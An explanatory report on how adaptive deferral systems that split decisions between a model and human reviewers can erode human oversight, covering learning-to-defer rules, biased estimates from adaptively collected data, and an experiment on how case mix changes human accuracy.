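# How adaptive deferral between people and AI can erode human oversight

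## How deferral works and how it can feed on itself

In a deferral system, a computer model and one or more people share a stream of decisions, and software chooses who decides each case. Online platforms moderate posts this way, with an algorithm handling the obvious violations and human moderators screening the rest. Payment companies use deferral against fraud, and researchers have proposed it for reading chest X-rays. A model is fast and cheap, but a person often knows something about the case that the model doesn't have access to. Deciding cases also keeps people close enough to the work to notice when the model goes wrong, so anything that reduces their share of the decisions affects human oversight as well as efficiency.

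Suppose a model and four reviewers at an insurance office share 1,000 claims a week. The software assigns 800 claims to the model and defers the other 200 to the reviewers, about 50 each. The human share, or the fraction of all cases that people decide, is 20 percent. Papers on the subject more often report coverage, which *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) defines as the percentage of cases that the model decides without human help. Coverage is one minus the human share, so here it is 80 percent.

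### The rule for a single case

Since the 1950s, researchers have built classifiers that can abstain when they are unsure. This approach, called rejection learning, takes no account of who handles the case afterwards. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" for a method that does, and used skin cancer to show why it is needed. Suppose a model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment. Rejection learning would pass them to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient would do better with the model's uncertain answer. The paper also proves that rejection learning is a special case of learning to defer in which the person's loss is the same on every case, which is true of few people.

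Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the idea into a form that much later work has adopted. Their system has two parts: a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, written r, which chooses between the classifier and the person. If every mistake costs the same, the best possible rejector is

r(x) = 1 if P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x), and r(x) = 0 otherwise.

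Here x is everything the software has on the claim, such as the amount, the photographs and the customer's history. y is the right answer, such as pay or refuse, and m is the reviewer's answer. P(m = y | x) is the chance that the reviewer is right on a claim with these features. P(y | x) is the chance that a given answer is right, and max P(y | x) is the highest such chance among all possible answers, so it is the chance of being right for a model that always picks the most likely answer. The claim goes to the reviewer when r(x) is 1, and the model decides when r(x) is 0.

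A storm-damage claim might have a 70 percent chance of being valid on the information in the file, so the model can do no better than recommend payment and be right 70 percent of the time. A reviewer who can telephone the claimant might be right 85 percent of the time, so the claim goes to her. On a cracked windscreen, the model might be right 98 percent of the time and the reviewer 95 percent, so the model keeps the claim. The rule picks whichever side is less likely to be wrong, with ties going to the person. If a reviewer's time has a price, the office adds that price to her chance of error, and she has to be better than the model by at least that margin to receive the claim. Because the rule compares them on each claim separately, a reviewer who is less accurate than the model on average can still receive plenty of work.

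The rule is optimal when it uses the true probabilities, which no office knows. Mozannar and Sontag estimate them from a sample of the expert's past decisions and then keep the rule fixed. Madras and colleagues call their method "adaptive" because training fits the model to a particular decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses. In this report, adaptive deferral means that the rule also keeps changing during use, in response to the observed results of the people and the model.

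Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, designed a system of this type for a pool of experts who come and go and whose reliability drifts. After each decision, the software receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. Updating the rule is useful because a rule fixed in January takes no account of what a reviewer has learned by June. The drawback is that the rule then depends on observed results while also determining which results are observed.

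### Evidence about one side only

The model costs almost nothing to run, so the office can run it on all 1,000 claims, including the 200 that the reviewers decide, and score it whenever the right answer becomes known. The office can measure a reviewer's accuracy only on claims that she received and that an audit, an appeal or a court later settled. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes this asymmetry for a forecasting system that can buy answers from experts. If the outcome becomes known after every round, the system can always compute the loss of its own prediction, even when it did not use that prediction, but it generally cannot compute the loss of an expert it did not ask.

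Measured human accuracy is the system's running estimate of how often people are right, based only on the cases they were given. True human accuracy is how often people would be right if they decided every case in a stated set. The deferral rule should be based on true accuracy, but only measured accuracy is available.

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, give the example of online fraud detection, where a model processes thousands of purchases a day and human analysts review only the most difficult, perhaps 5 percent. Standard learning-to-defer methods need a human answer for every case in their training data, but the running system has answers only for the cases the analysts reviewed. A statistical imitation of the analysts cannot reliably fill in the rest, because those cases are unlike the ones the analysts saw. Leitão and colleagues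 conclude that a company cannot refit such a deferral rule with the data its own operation produces.

Even the cases analysts decide themselves give them incomplete feedback. They can find out whether a purchase was fraudulent only if it was approved, so an analyst who declines one never learns whether she was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

In some workplaces, the model's accuracy goes unobserved rather than the people's. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers queries with the help of a few busy experts. The right answer becomes known only if an expert reviews the query, so the model's accuracy is unobserved on every query it keeps. Overestimating the model then does the same damage as underestimating the people, because the queries that would expose the error stop going to the experts.

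### Four links

Suppose the insurance office updates its rule every Monday from recent results. The loop begins when one reviewer's measured accuracy falls. She may be tired, she may not yet have learned a new kind of claim, or she may have made a few mistakes close together by chance. A few dozen settled claims give the software little basis for telling these explanations apart.

From Monday, the rule sends her 10 claims a week instead of 50. The system now gets new evidence about her at a fifth of the old rate, so if its estimate was wrong, correcting it takes about five times as long. If she gets no claims at all, the error can last indefinitely. Montreuil and colleagues describe a version of this in which the expert is not at fault. Their system learns to correct an expert's predictable biases, but while the correction is still crude, the system can rate the expert as not worth consulting.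 It may then stop requesting the answers it needs to improve the correction. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when an expert has recovered from a bad spell.

The 10 claims that remain are also unlikely to be a fair sample of the former 50, because deferral is designed to leave people with the cases the model handles badly. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), the software deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 wildlife photographs from the Serengeti. The model was right on 97.8 percent of the images it kept and 57.7 percent of those it deferred. Images that are hard for a model need not be hard for people, and in that experiment the software leaned towards deferring empty scenes because people made their mistakes mostly on pictures with animals. In an insurance office, though,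 blurred photographs and contradictory statements are hard for both the model and the reviewer. The reviewer's record gets worse although she has not changed, and Pesenti and colleagues found that a lopsided mix of cases can itself lower the accuracy of human judgement.

Finally, a reviewer who sees 10 claims a week instead of 50 gets less practice, and over months her true accuracy may fall towards the estimate that had been too low. If it does, she makes more mistakes, her measured accuracy drops again, and the following Monday's rule sends her even fewer claims. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that overseeing an automated system wears down the abilities that oversight requires. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) present a mathematical model in which delegation responds to performance and skill decays without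 use.

### Why nobody need notice

An office that watches only its overall accuracy can miss all of this. Suppose 100 of the weekly claims concern burst pipes, and the reviewers decide 90 of these correctly while the model would decide 85. The software underestimates the reviewers' accuracy and gives all 100 to the model. In the same month, a software upgrade raises accuracy on the other 900 claims from 93 to 94 percent. The number of claims the office decides correctly each week rises from 927 to 931. The weekly report shows this improvement but not that the office now gets five fewer burst-pipe claims right than it would have with the reviewers.

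The loss can also take time to appear. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, AI assistance can raise performance at first but leave it, in the long run, below what the same person would have reached without AI. A trial that ended during the early period would appear successful. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that a single measurement taken while people have the assistance cannot show whether they are learning less or keeping the skill. That requires measuring unaided performance, meaning how well people do the task without automated help, and an office whose model never breaks down has no routine occasion to do this.

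This would matter less if the model always performed as well as estimated. Mou and colleagues' system moves work to the model when the expert's performance declines, and they warn that this can reduce human oversight if the model errs.

### Warranted shift or lock-in

A fall in the share of cases decided by people is warranted if people are less accurate than the model on the cases that moved to it. The result is lock-in if the share stays low because the system no longer produces the evidence, or people no longer get the practice, needed to raise it. The practical test for lock-in is whether errors in how the system assigns cases could still be detected.

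A shift of claims to the model can be justified when it begins and continue after the reason for it is gone. The model may be better in the spring, but the reviewers may catch up after a summer of training, and the office will never learn of it if no claims reach them. Lost practice also makes it harder to judge whether a shift was justified. An office that wrongly took work away from a good reviewer may test her two years later and find her worse than the model, but only because the original mistake deprived her of practice. To judge the shift fairly, one has to know how well she reviewed claims when they began to move to the model.

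The size of the human share doesn't settle either question. If the office kept only 20 claims a week for its reviewers but drew them at random, it would collect about 1,000 human decisions a year and could detect a recovery in the reviewers' accuracy as the right answers came in. Giving people cases to learn how accurate they are, even when the model looks better, is called exploration. Dang and colleagues include it in their rule. On most rounds the system takes the option with the highest score, but with a small probability it picks at random among all available options. A minimum human share that applies regardless of the current estimates can also keep evidence coming, provided that the cases people receive are varied enough to be informative.

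Sending no queries to people can be justified, given the penalties set for reviews and errors. In one simulation by Saketos and colleagues, the penalty was 3 units for an expert review and 2 for a wrong answer, so consulting an expert could never reduce the total penalty. Both the learning system and an ideal one that knew the model's true accuracy sent nothing to the experts. The model alone was right on 67.8 percent of queries. When reviews carried no penalty, the system deferred nearly half of the queries and overall accuracy was about 90 percent. Whether the penalties were sensible is a decision for whoever set them.

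The same paper gives an unusually clear example of lock-in. Saketos and colleagues tested a simple rule that relies on the running average of the model's observed accuracy at each level of confidence. If the first few reviews at some level happen to overstate the model's accuracy, the rule stops deferring queries at that level, so no further reviews arrive and the average never changes. They ran the rule 100 times, with 100,000 queries in each run, on each of nine combinations of language model and question set. In all nine, the runs that deferred less tended to do worse, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95.

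Across runs of the simple rule on one set of mathematics problems, the share of deferred queries ranged from 15 to 31 percent, and the excess cost over the ideal policy ranged from 11 to 10,658. A more cautious rule keeps deferring until even a low estimate of the model's accuracy is good enough. Its excess cost on the same problems averaged 115, against 1,141 for the simple rule. The simple rule's best run still beat the cautious rule's average, so an operator who saw only that run would have had no reason to change anything.

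The experts in that simulation never make mistakes and never get out of practice, so it isolates the loss of evidence from the rest of the loop. Huang and Vishnoi isolate the decay of skill. In their basic equations, delegation responds to the person's actual skill, measured without error, and the person can still end up permanently reliant on the AI because that skill has decayed. The Serengeti figures concern only which cases a model leaves to people. Real workplaces mix these effects, often without records that would separate them, and a case that clearly shows one link may provide no evidence about the other three.

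## A good reviewer dropped after a few early errors

A deferral system can drop a good reviewer even if nobody's skill changes. Suppose the insurance office hires a reviewer who is right on 90 percent of claims, while the model is right on 85 percent. All claims are equally hard, and one mistake does not make another more likely. The software checks her accuracy once, after her first ten claims. If it is below 85 percent, the model permanently takes over her work.

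She needs at least nine correct decisions to pass, since eight would give her a record of 80 percent. The chance of ten correct decisions is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 34.9 percent, and the chance of exactly nine is 38.7 percent. So there is about a 26 percent chance that the office drops her. If it does, it will get 85 of every 100 later claims right, instead of the 90 she would have got right.

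The reviewers the office drops this way have an average record of about 77 percent, which never changes because they get no more claims. The records of those who stay settle close to 90 percent. If the office hired many reviewers, the long-run records of both groups together would average about 86.5 percent, even though every reviewer is right 90 percent of the time.

A longer trial helps. The table also covers reviewers who are right only 80 percent of the time, whom the office would want to drop.

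| Claims before the single check | 90% reviewers dropped | Average record of those dropped | 80% reviewers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 77% | 38% |
| 50 | 12% | 82% | 19% |
| 100 | 4% | 83% | 13% |

Waiting longer to judge reviewers lets weak ones keep deciding claims in the meantime. A reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time makes on average 2.5 more mistakes than the model would over 50 claims, compared with half a mistake more over ten. Checking more often instead of waiting removes more of the good reviewers. If the office looks at the running record after ten claims and again after 20, it drops 30 percent of them instead of 26, because each check is another chance to drop a reviewer and later checks can't reinstate her.

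### Why only underestimates last

At the ten-claim check, the records are accurate on average. Reviewers who pass average 94.7 percent and those who fail average 76.8 percent, for an overall average of 90 percent. The records become biased afterwards, because only the reviewers who passed keep deciding claims. They were a little lucky, and their records fall back to 90 percent as they decide more. The reviewers who failed were unlucky, but they get no more claims, so their records don't change. If a reviewer with eight out of ten correct were given four more claims, she would get all four right about two times in three, which would raise her record to 12 out of 14, or 86 percent.

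Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on any stove lid, even a cold one. They argued that people and organisations that repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also makes the learner stay longer with options that really are poor, which is the trade-off in the longer trials above.

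*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* notes that the effect depends on what the learner finds out about the option it rejected. An office that still learned how a dropped reviewer would have decided could correct its mistake, though human managers might still be slow to do so. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people who saw only the results of their own choices picked the better option 44 percent of the time when an option improved over time and 67 percent when one declined. When people saw the results of both options, the gap narrowed to 52 versus 64 percent. Missing evidence therefore explains only part of people's reluctance to return to something that has improved.

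### Fewer claims instead of none

Many deferral systems would reduce a reviewer's share without ending it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) proved that the bias remains even in such systems. In its example, a learner draws two results from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, then draws ten more if their average is positive and only one more otherwise. The expected average of all the results is −0.141, and 58.7 percent of such learners end up with an average below zero. This happens because ten more results shrink a starting average of +1 to about 0.17 in expectation, while one more result shrinks a starting average of −1 only to about −0.67.

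The theorem holds for any distribution of results with a finite mean, as long as a better start always leads to a larger second sample. If a worse start leads to a larger second sample, the bias reverses. An office that gave a reviewer extra claims after a poor first week would therefore tend to overrate its reviewers slightly.

Suppose the office gives the 90 percent reviewer 50 more claims if she passes the ten-claim check and ten more if she fails. Her record after the second batch averages 88.8 percent, which is still too low. But 62 percent of the reviewers who failed the first check are back at 85 percent or better after ten more claims. The record is biased whether or not reviewers who fail get more claims, but lock-in is much less likely if they do. Denrell also notes that the bias eventually disappears as samples accumulate.

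Giving small samples less weight does not entirely remove the problem. Denrell considers Bayesian learners, who start from a correct view of how good options generally are and adjust it only as far as the evidence justifies. Their beliefs are unbiased when averaged over all learners and options. But when the distributions are normal and a better first impression leads to a larger second sample, more than half of these learners end up with a belief below the general average.

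### Negative bias as a theorem

Statisticians study the same problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the one it chose. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves that, under two conditions, the average observed result for every option is, in expectation, no higher than its true mean.

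The first condition, "Exploit", requires that if the rule would pick an option with a given record, it would also pick that option with a better record from the same number of tries, all else being equal. The second is "Independence of Irrelevant Options". In the insurance office, it means that if Anna does not get a claim, her past results don't affect whether Ben or Carla gets it. With only two options, Exploit alone is enough. The bias is zero only if the number of times the rule picks an option does not depend on that option's results.

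Nie and colleagues work out a small case exactly. Two reviewers each check one claim, and a third claim goes to whoever did better, or to the first reviewer if they tie. If the first is right with probability p and the second with probability q, the bias in the first reviewer's record is −½p(1 − p)q. If p is 90 percent and q is 85 percent, the first reviewer's record after the third claim is on average 3.8 percentage points too low, and the second's is only 0.6 points too low. The better reviewer can therefore have the larger bias.

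Their simulations compared several common rules. The simplest, called greedy, always picks the option with the best record so far. Another, lil' UCB, adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried. With three options, both rules produced estimates that were too low for every option. The bias in the estimate for the best option soon vanished under lil' UCB but levelled off under the greedy rule, because in some runs the greedy rule had settled on a worse option and stopped trying the best one. In a separate test of two options with true means of 1.0 and 0.75, the greedy rule's estimates were still 0.20 too low after 1,000 rounds. A version that made one choice in ten at random had almost no bias in long runs.

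Statistical corrections can also reduce the bias. The simplest takes two results each time and uses one to decide what to try next and the other only to estimate accuracy. This gives an unbiased average, but in the 1,000-round test it reduced the typical squared error of the estimates by only about 10 percent. Correcting the average also does not supply the missing results for a particular reviewer. Nie and colleagues' method removed almost all of the error in that test, but it adds random noise to the choices. With the noise level they used, a rule given both true means would still pick the worse option about 44 percent of the time, so much of the improvement probably comes from the extra evidence.

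### How often the best option disappears

A negative average bias does not measure how often a rule abandons the best option. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the classic example of a greedy rule that starts with one result from each option. If the better option fails and the worse one succeeds, the rule never tries the better one again. With two reviewers who are right 90 and 85 percent of the time, the better reviewer has an 8.5 percent chance of being dropped this way.

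That accident becomes very unlikely when the rule starts with more results. But *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general proof that greedy rules can still fail with substantial probability, even after many initial samples. If the rule can use any value within a fixed number of standard errors of its estimate, the chance of permanent failure still has a lower bound that does not shrink as decisions accumulate. To avoid this, the number of standard errors has to grow slowly with the number of decisions.

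Banihashem and colleagues studied customers who choose between two products after reading earlier reviews. They found that a small fraction of optimists, who give a doubtful product the benefit of the doubt, greatly reduces the losses. Pessimism did not help in their setting. The cautious rule from Saketos and colleagues does avoid lock-in, because its low estimate of the model's accuracy sends more queries to experts, whose answers then show how accurate the model is. In the insurance office, by contrast, a low opinion of a reviewer cuts off the evidence about her.

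### When a record errs upwards

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, because it suggests that averages from adaptive data are always biased downwards, while the theorem covers only an option and a finishing time fixed in advance. They separate three decisions that can depend on the results: which option to try next, when to stop, and which option to report. Trying an option more often when it does well pushes its average down. Stopping sooner because results are good pushes the average up, and so does reporting the option that did best.

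For example, suppose the office ends a reviewer's trial at her first correct decision. If she is right 90 percent of the time, her record at the end averages 94.8 percent. If the office instead tries ten such reviewers on ten claims each and reports the best record, there is a 98.6 percent chance that at least one has a perfect score. When all three decisions depend on the results, the overall bias can go either way. Shin and colleagues proved that for lil' UCB, the option reported as best at the end always has a positive bias.

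If the office chose the model from several products because it scored best in a test, that score probably overstates its accuracy, whereas the records of dropped reviewers understate theirs. Results from daily use would correct the model's figure, because the model keeps deciding claims whose outcomes the office can check.

Shin and colleagues also give a formula that applies when the option is fixed in advance, whatever the stopping rule:

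bias = −Cov(record, number of claims) / E(number of claims).

If reviewers with better records receive more claims, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. A related result suggests pooling the records as a simple precaution. If the office divides the total correct decisions of many equally good reviewers by their total claims, the result approaches the true 90 percent, even under the ten-claim rule. Averaging the reviewers' separate percentages gives 86.5 percent, because a dropped reviewer's ten claims then count as much as another reviewer's thousands.

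### The effective exploration rate

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the size of the bias for rules that score every option and pick the highest. In the main case, the score is the option's average result plus a bonus of f/√n, where n is how often the rule has tried the option and f usually grows slowly over time. The size of the bias depends on what they call the effective exploration rate, Γ, which equals f for scores of this form. If chance moves an option's average by one standard error, the number of times the rule picks it changes by a fraction of roughly 2/Γ, so when Γ is high, luck has little influence on who gets the work.

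Measured in standard errors, the bias of an option that ties with others for best is approximately

−(σ/Γ)(1 − 1/m),

where σ is the standard deviation of its results and m is the number of tied options. For a worse option, the factor in brackets is 1. For a single best option it is zero, and the bias that remains is far smaller. Under UCB1, a widely used rule with f = √(2 log t) after t decisions, going from 1,000 decisions to a million reduces the bias in standard errors by only about 30 percent. Doubling f would halve it, but would roughly quadruple the cost of trying worse options.

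This matters to an office that tests whether a reviewer has fallen below a required standard. In an example by Wang and colleagues with three equally good options, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time does so 6.8 percent of the time after 1,000 decisions, and still 6.6 percent after 10,000. The calculation assumes normally distributed results, so it is only a rough guide for decisions that are either right or wrong.

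The formula does not apply to the ten-claim rule because the formula requires enough exploration for every option to keep receiving trials. Wang and colleagues exclude the greedy rule because it can permanently stop choosing the best option. With enough exploration, a reviewer who is clearly the best gets an almost unbiased record.

### Is it right to drop a worse reviewer?

An office manager might reply that the software is supposed to drop reviewers who do worse than the model, and often it should. Suppose half of all new reviewers are right 90 percent of the time and half 80 percent, and the model takes over the claims of anyone the office drops. With the ten-claim check, the office eventually gets 85.9 percent of claims right, compared with 85 percent if it kept everyone or used only the model. The figure would rise to 86.7 percent if the office checked after 50 claims, and to 87.5 percent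 if it knew each reviewer's true accuracy.

Dropping people quickly can even be the best policy. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) found that the greedy rule outperformed leading alternatives when there were many options and relatively little time. An office with hundreds of reviewers and a six-week backlog might lose little by dropping some good ones, since others as good would remain. With only one reviewer and one model, there is no other reviewer to take the place of a good one who is dropped.

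The ten-claim example shows that a rule of this type will sometimes drop the better judge, and that the office will not be able to see the mistake in its own records. It does not show that any particular reviewer deserved to stay, or that people should decide more claims overall. Underestimating a reviewer who is worse than the model does not reduce accuracy if the office would have dropped her anyway.

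In the mixed group, about 30 percent of the reviewers who are dropped after ten claims are better than the model. Among those dropped with exactly eight correct decisions, 39 percent are better. These better reviewers have the same record as the weaker ones who also got eight right, so the office could tell them apart only by giving them more claims.

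## An experiment in which the choice of deferred cases changed human accuracy

The unlucky reviewers in the ten-claim example had misleading records because ten claims are too few. Records of thousands of claims can also be misleading if the model and the reviewers decide different kinds of claims. Case mix is the proportion of easy and hard cases, or of different classes, among the cases a person receives.

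Suppose 800 of the insurance office's 1,000 weekly claims are easy and 200 are hard.

| Who decides | Easy claims right | Hard claims right | All claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide everything | 95% | 75% | 91% |
| Model decides everything | 96% | 65% | 89.8% |
| Model decides easy claims, reviewers decide hard ones | 96% | 75% | 91.8% |

The best arrangement is for the model to decide the easy claims and the reviewers to decide the hard ones. Because the reviewers then see only hard claims, their accuracy is 75 percent, compared with 91 percent when they decided every claim. The model's accuracy is 96 percent because it decides only easy claims.

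A rule that compares the two records will assign the hard claims to the model too. Overall accuracy then falls to 89.8 percent, lower than the reviewers achieved without the model. The model's record also falls to 89.8 percent, but the rule never reverses the change, because that is still well above the reviewers' 75 percent and the reviewers get no new claims that could raise their record. More data would not have prevented the mistake, since 75 and 96 percent were both accurate measurements.

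### Comparing both on the same claims

The office can avoid this mistake by scoring the model on the 200 hard claims as well. The model would get 65 percent of them right, against the reviewers' 75. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, base their evaluation method on this comparison:

effect of deferring = share of deferred cases the person gets right − share of the same cases the model gets right.

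In the office, the effect is 10 percentage points. Palomba and colleagues also prove that the gain in overall accuracy, which most papers report, equals this effect multiplied by the share of cases that humans decide. Here that is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, the difference between 91.8 and 89.8 percent. If the reviewers had the same 10-point advantage but decided only 2 percent of claims, they would raise overall accuracy by 0.2 points. A manager who looked only at the overall figure could easily think the office didn't need the reviewers.

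Palomba and colleagues measured the effect on one artificial and four real datasets. When the system deferred 10 percent of cases, people beat the model on those cases by about 30 points on abusive tweets and 27 points on everyday photographs. On pictures of galaxies, people did worse than the model on the deferred cases whenever the system deferred more than 30 percent of the pictures, which would have justified giving the model more of that work. Averages can also hide differences between groups. On chest X-rays, with 20 percent deferred, human readers added 26 points of accuracy for male patients, but the gain for female patients was smaller and not statistically reliable.

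Once the model has taken over all the hard claims, the office has no current human decisions on them to compare with the model's. If the reviewers kept a few easy claims, the office could still compare 95 percent with 96 on those, but it would learn nothing about hard claims from that.

Palomba and colleagues offer a partial substitute that works for systems that rank cases by a score and defer those above a cutoff. Their method compares human accuracy just above the cutoff with model accuracy just below it, assuming that cases so close together are alike. It covers only borderline cases and requires people to decide the cases on one side of the cutoff. Many of the estimates on real data were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

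Both methods assume that the result on one case does not depend on how the system assigned the others. In the office, this means that a reviewer who gets 75 percent of hard claims right would do so whether she saw them one after another or scattered among easy ones. Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the mix of cases affects people's accuracy.

### Which cases reach people

They first examined the mix of cases that three methods defer to people. The simplest, Selective Prediction, defers the cases on which the model is least confident. Compare Confidence also trains a second model to predict human errors, and defers when people seem more likely than the first model to be right. Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and the deferral score together.

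The chest X-ray task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which appeared in only 3.21 percent of the training images. When the methods deferred 10 percent of all scans, Realizable Surrogate deferred 38.1 percent of the pneumothorax scans, Compare Confidence 46 percent and Selective Prediction 48.3 percent. As the methods deferred more scans overall, the share of pneumothorax scans they deferred rose to as much as 100 percent.

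This may be appropriate, since a model trained on few collapsed lungs probably should defer them to people. It can also make the mix of scans people receive more balanced. If 3.21 percent of the scans in daily use showed pneumothorax, people would receive about 100 of every 1,000 scans, and 12 to 16 of those would show it. The condition would still be uncommon in their work, but four or five times as common as among all scans.

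One class can dominate the deferred cases when it is scarce in the training data but common in the cases the model later handles. Pesenti and colleagues created this situation in three other datasets by removing training examples of one class and retraining the system, again with 10 percent of cases deferred. The table gives that class's share of the deferred cases before and after the removal.

| Method | Galaxies | Tweets | Everyday photographs |
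|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable Surrogate | 51.3% → 89.7% | 47.2% → 92.5% | 5.6% → 29.9% |
| Selective Prediction | 53.2% → 91.2% | 47.4% → 91.9% | 6.8% → 27.3% |
| Compare Confidence | 45.9% → 67.4% | 50.2% → 89.8% | 6.5% → 33.0% |

The photographs belong to ten classes, so a share of 30 percent is about three times an even one.

### The galaxy experiment

In the second part, Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 people online and kept the results of the 226 who stayed on the experiment's page. Each participant sorted 150 galaxies into "smooth" ones, which fade gradually from the centre, and "non-smooth" ones, which have visible features such as spiral arms. The instructions explained that an AI model had deferred these images to people because it judged human involvement safer or better. Participants saw six examples of each type and did four practice trials, but never learned whether their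 answers were right.

One group received equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies. For another, 90 percent of the galaxies were smooth, and for the third, 90 percent were non-smooth. All three groups saw images from the same two pools of 135, which the researchers had selected from the images that Realizable Surrogate deferred. The images were therefore about equally difficult for every group, and only the proportions differed.

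| Mix | Smooth galaxies right | Non-smooth galaxies right | All images right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the group averages. People did worse on whichever type they saw most. The 10-point fall on smooth galaxies and the 13-point fall on non-smooth ones were both statistically significant. They were more accurate on the rarer type than the balanced group was, although this difference was not significant for smooth galaxies.

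The paper's main statistical test showed no overall effect of the mix, even though accuracy fell from 75 percent to 65 or 66, because the test gives the two galaxy types equal weight. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62 percent of those correctly and 86 percent of the other type. The simple average is 74 percent, almost the same as in the balanced group. But nine in ten of their images were smooth galaxies, so their overall accuracy was much closer to 62 percent.

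### Why accuracy fell on the common type

Most research on rare targets would predict the opposite result. People searching for a target, such as a weapon in luggage or a tumour on a scan, miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering that the target was absent when targets were rare. They found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other items. The average shift may be overstated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

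If the galaxy participants had behaved this way, those who saw mostly smooth galaxies would have called too many galaxies smooth, and their accuracy on non-smooth ones would have fallen. Instead, they answered "non-smooth" about 43 percent of the time, although only 10 percent of their galaxies were non-smooth. The group with mostly non-smooth galaxies answered "smooth" about 40 percent of the time. Some of these answers were ordinary mistakes. At the balanced group's error rates, the two groups would have given the rarer answer 33 and 27 percent of the time, respectively.

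The two lopsided groups do not seem to have become much worse at seeing the difference between the types. A standard measure of this ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of smooth galaxies that people called smooth, F is the share of non-smooth galaxies that they called smooth, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The group averages give a d′ of roughly 1.4 for the balanced group, 1.4 for the mostly smooth group and 1.2 for the mostly non-smooth group. What changed most was how readily people gave each answer.

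Pesenti and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the test-taker's effect. Students in a multiple-choice exam expect the right answers to be spread around, so after a run of Cs they may doubt a C they would otherwise have chosen. Similarly, a participant who has called eight galaxies in a row smooth may look for a reason to call the ninth something else. When participants in the lopsided groups changed from their previous answer, the change was more likely to be wrong after a long run of identical answers than after a short one, which was not true of the balanced group.

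This is weak evidence, because the same pattern would appear if people paid no attention to runs. In the mostly smooth group, "smooth" answers were right about 98 percent of the time and "non-smooth" answers only about 20 percent. Long runs were usually runs of "smooth", so a change after one was usually a change to "non-smooth", which was probably wrong regardless of the run's length. Pesenti and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and inconclusive.

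The lack of feedback is another possible explanation, which they do not discuss. When people sort ambiguous items without feedback, they sometimes widen a category as its members become rare. In one experiment, participants began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rarer. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial makes the ordinary prevalence effect considerably larger, and they describe sorting experiments in which the effect reversed without feedback.

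But tests with medical images have found little or no reversal. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify abnormal white blood cells, which made up half of the images at first and then a fifth. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when such cells became rarer, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, also found no prevalence effect without feedback, and at most a slight reversal. The shift in the galaxy experiment was much larger, so the lack of feedback may not fully explain it. The galaxy experiment also used a more extreme mix, with a prevalence of 10 percent instead of 20.

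If most of the claims deferred to the insurance office's reviewers are valid, reviewers who never learn the outcomes might refuse too many valid claims, as the galaxy participants called too many smooth galaxies non-smooth. Reviewers who learned each outcome immediately might instead approve too many fraudulent claims. An audit report that arrives weeks later could have a different effect from immediate feedback. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback given only after a block of trials, but all six estimates of that effect came from a single publication.

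The galaxy experiment is also a limited guide to professional work. The participants were members of the public who had just learned the task, and the session took about ten minutes. Accuracy did not change between the first, second and third sets of 50 images, so fatigue is an unlikely cause, but the session was far too short to show whether people adapt over weeks or lose skill over months. The researchers tested only an even split and two extreme mixes. They also fixed each mix in advance, whereas adaptive deferral would change the number and type of images in response to performance.

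### People who did better on deferred images

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 196 people to identify the objects in 20 distorted photographs each, choosing from 16 categories such as aeroplane, bear and boat. Those who received images that a model had deferred were right 84.5 percent of the time if they knew about the deferral and 83.7 percent if they did not. People who received randomly chosen images were right 67.1 percent of the time. The model alone would have got 60 percent of the deferred images right.

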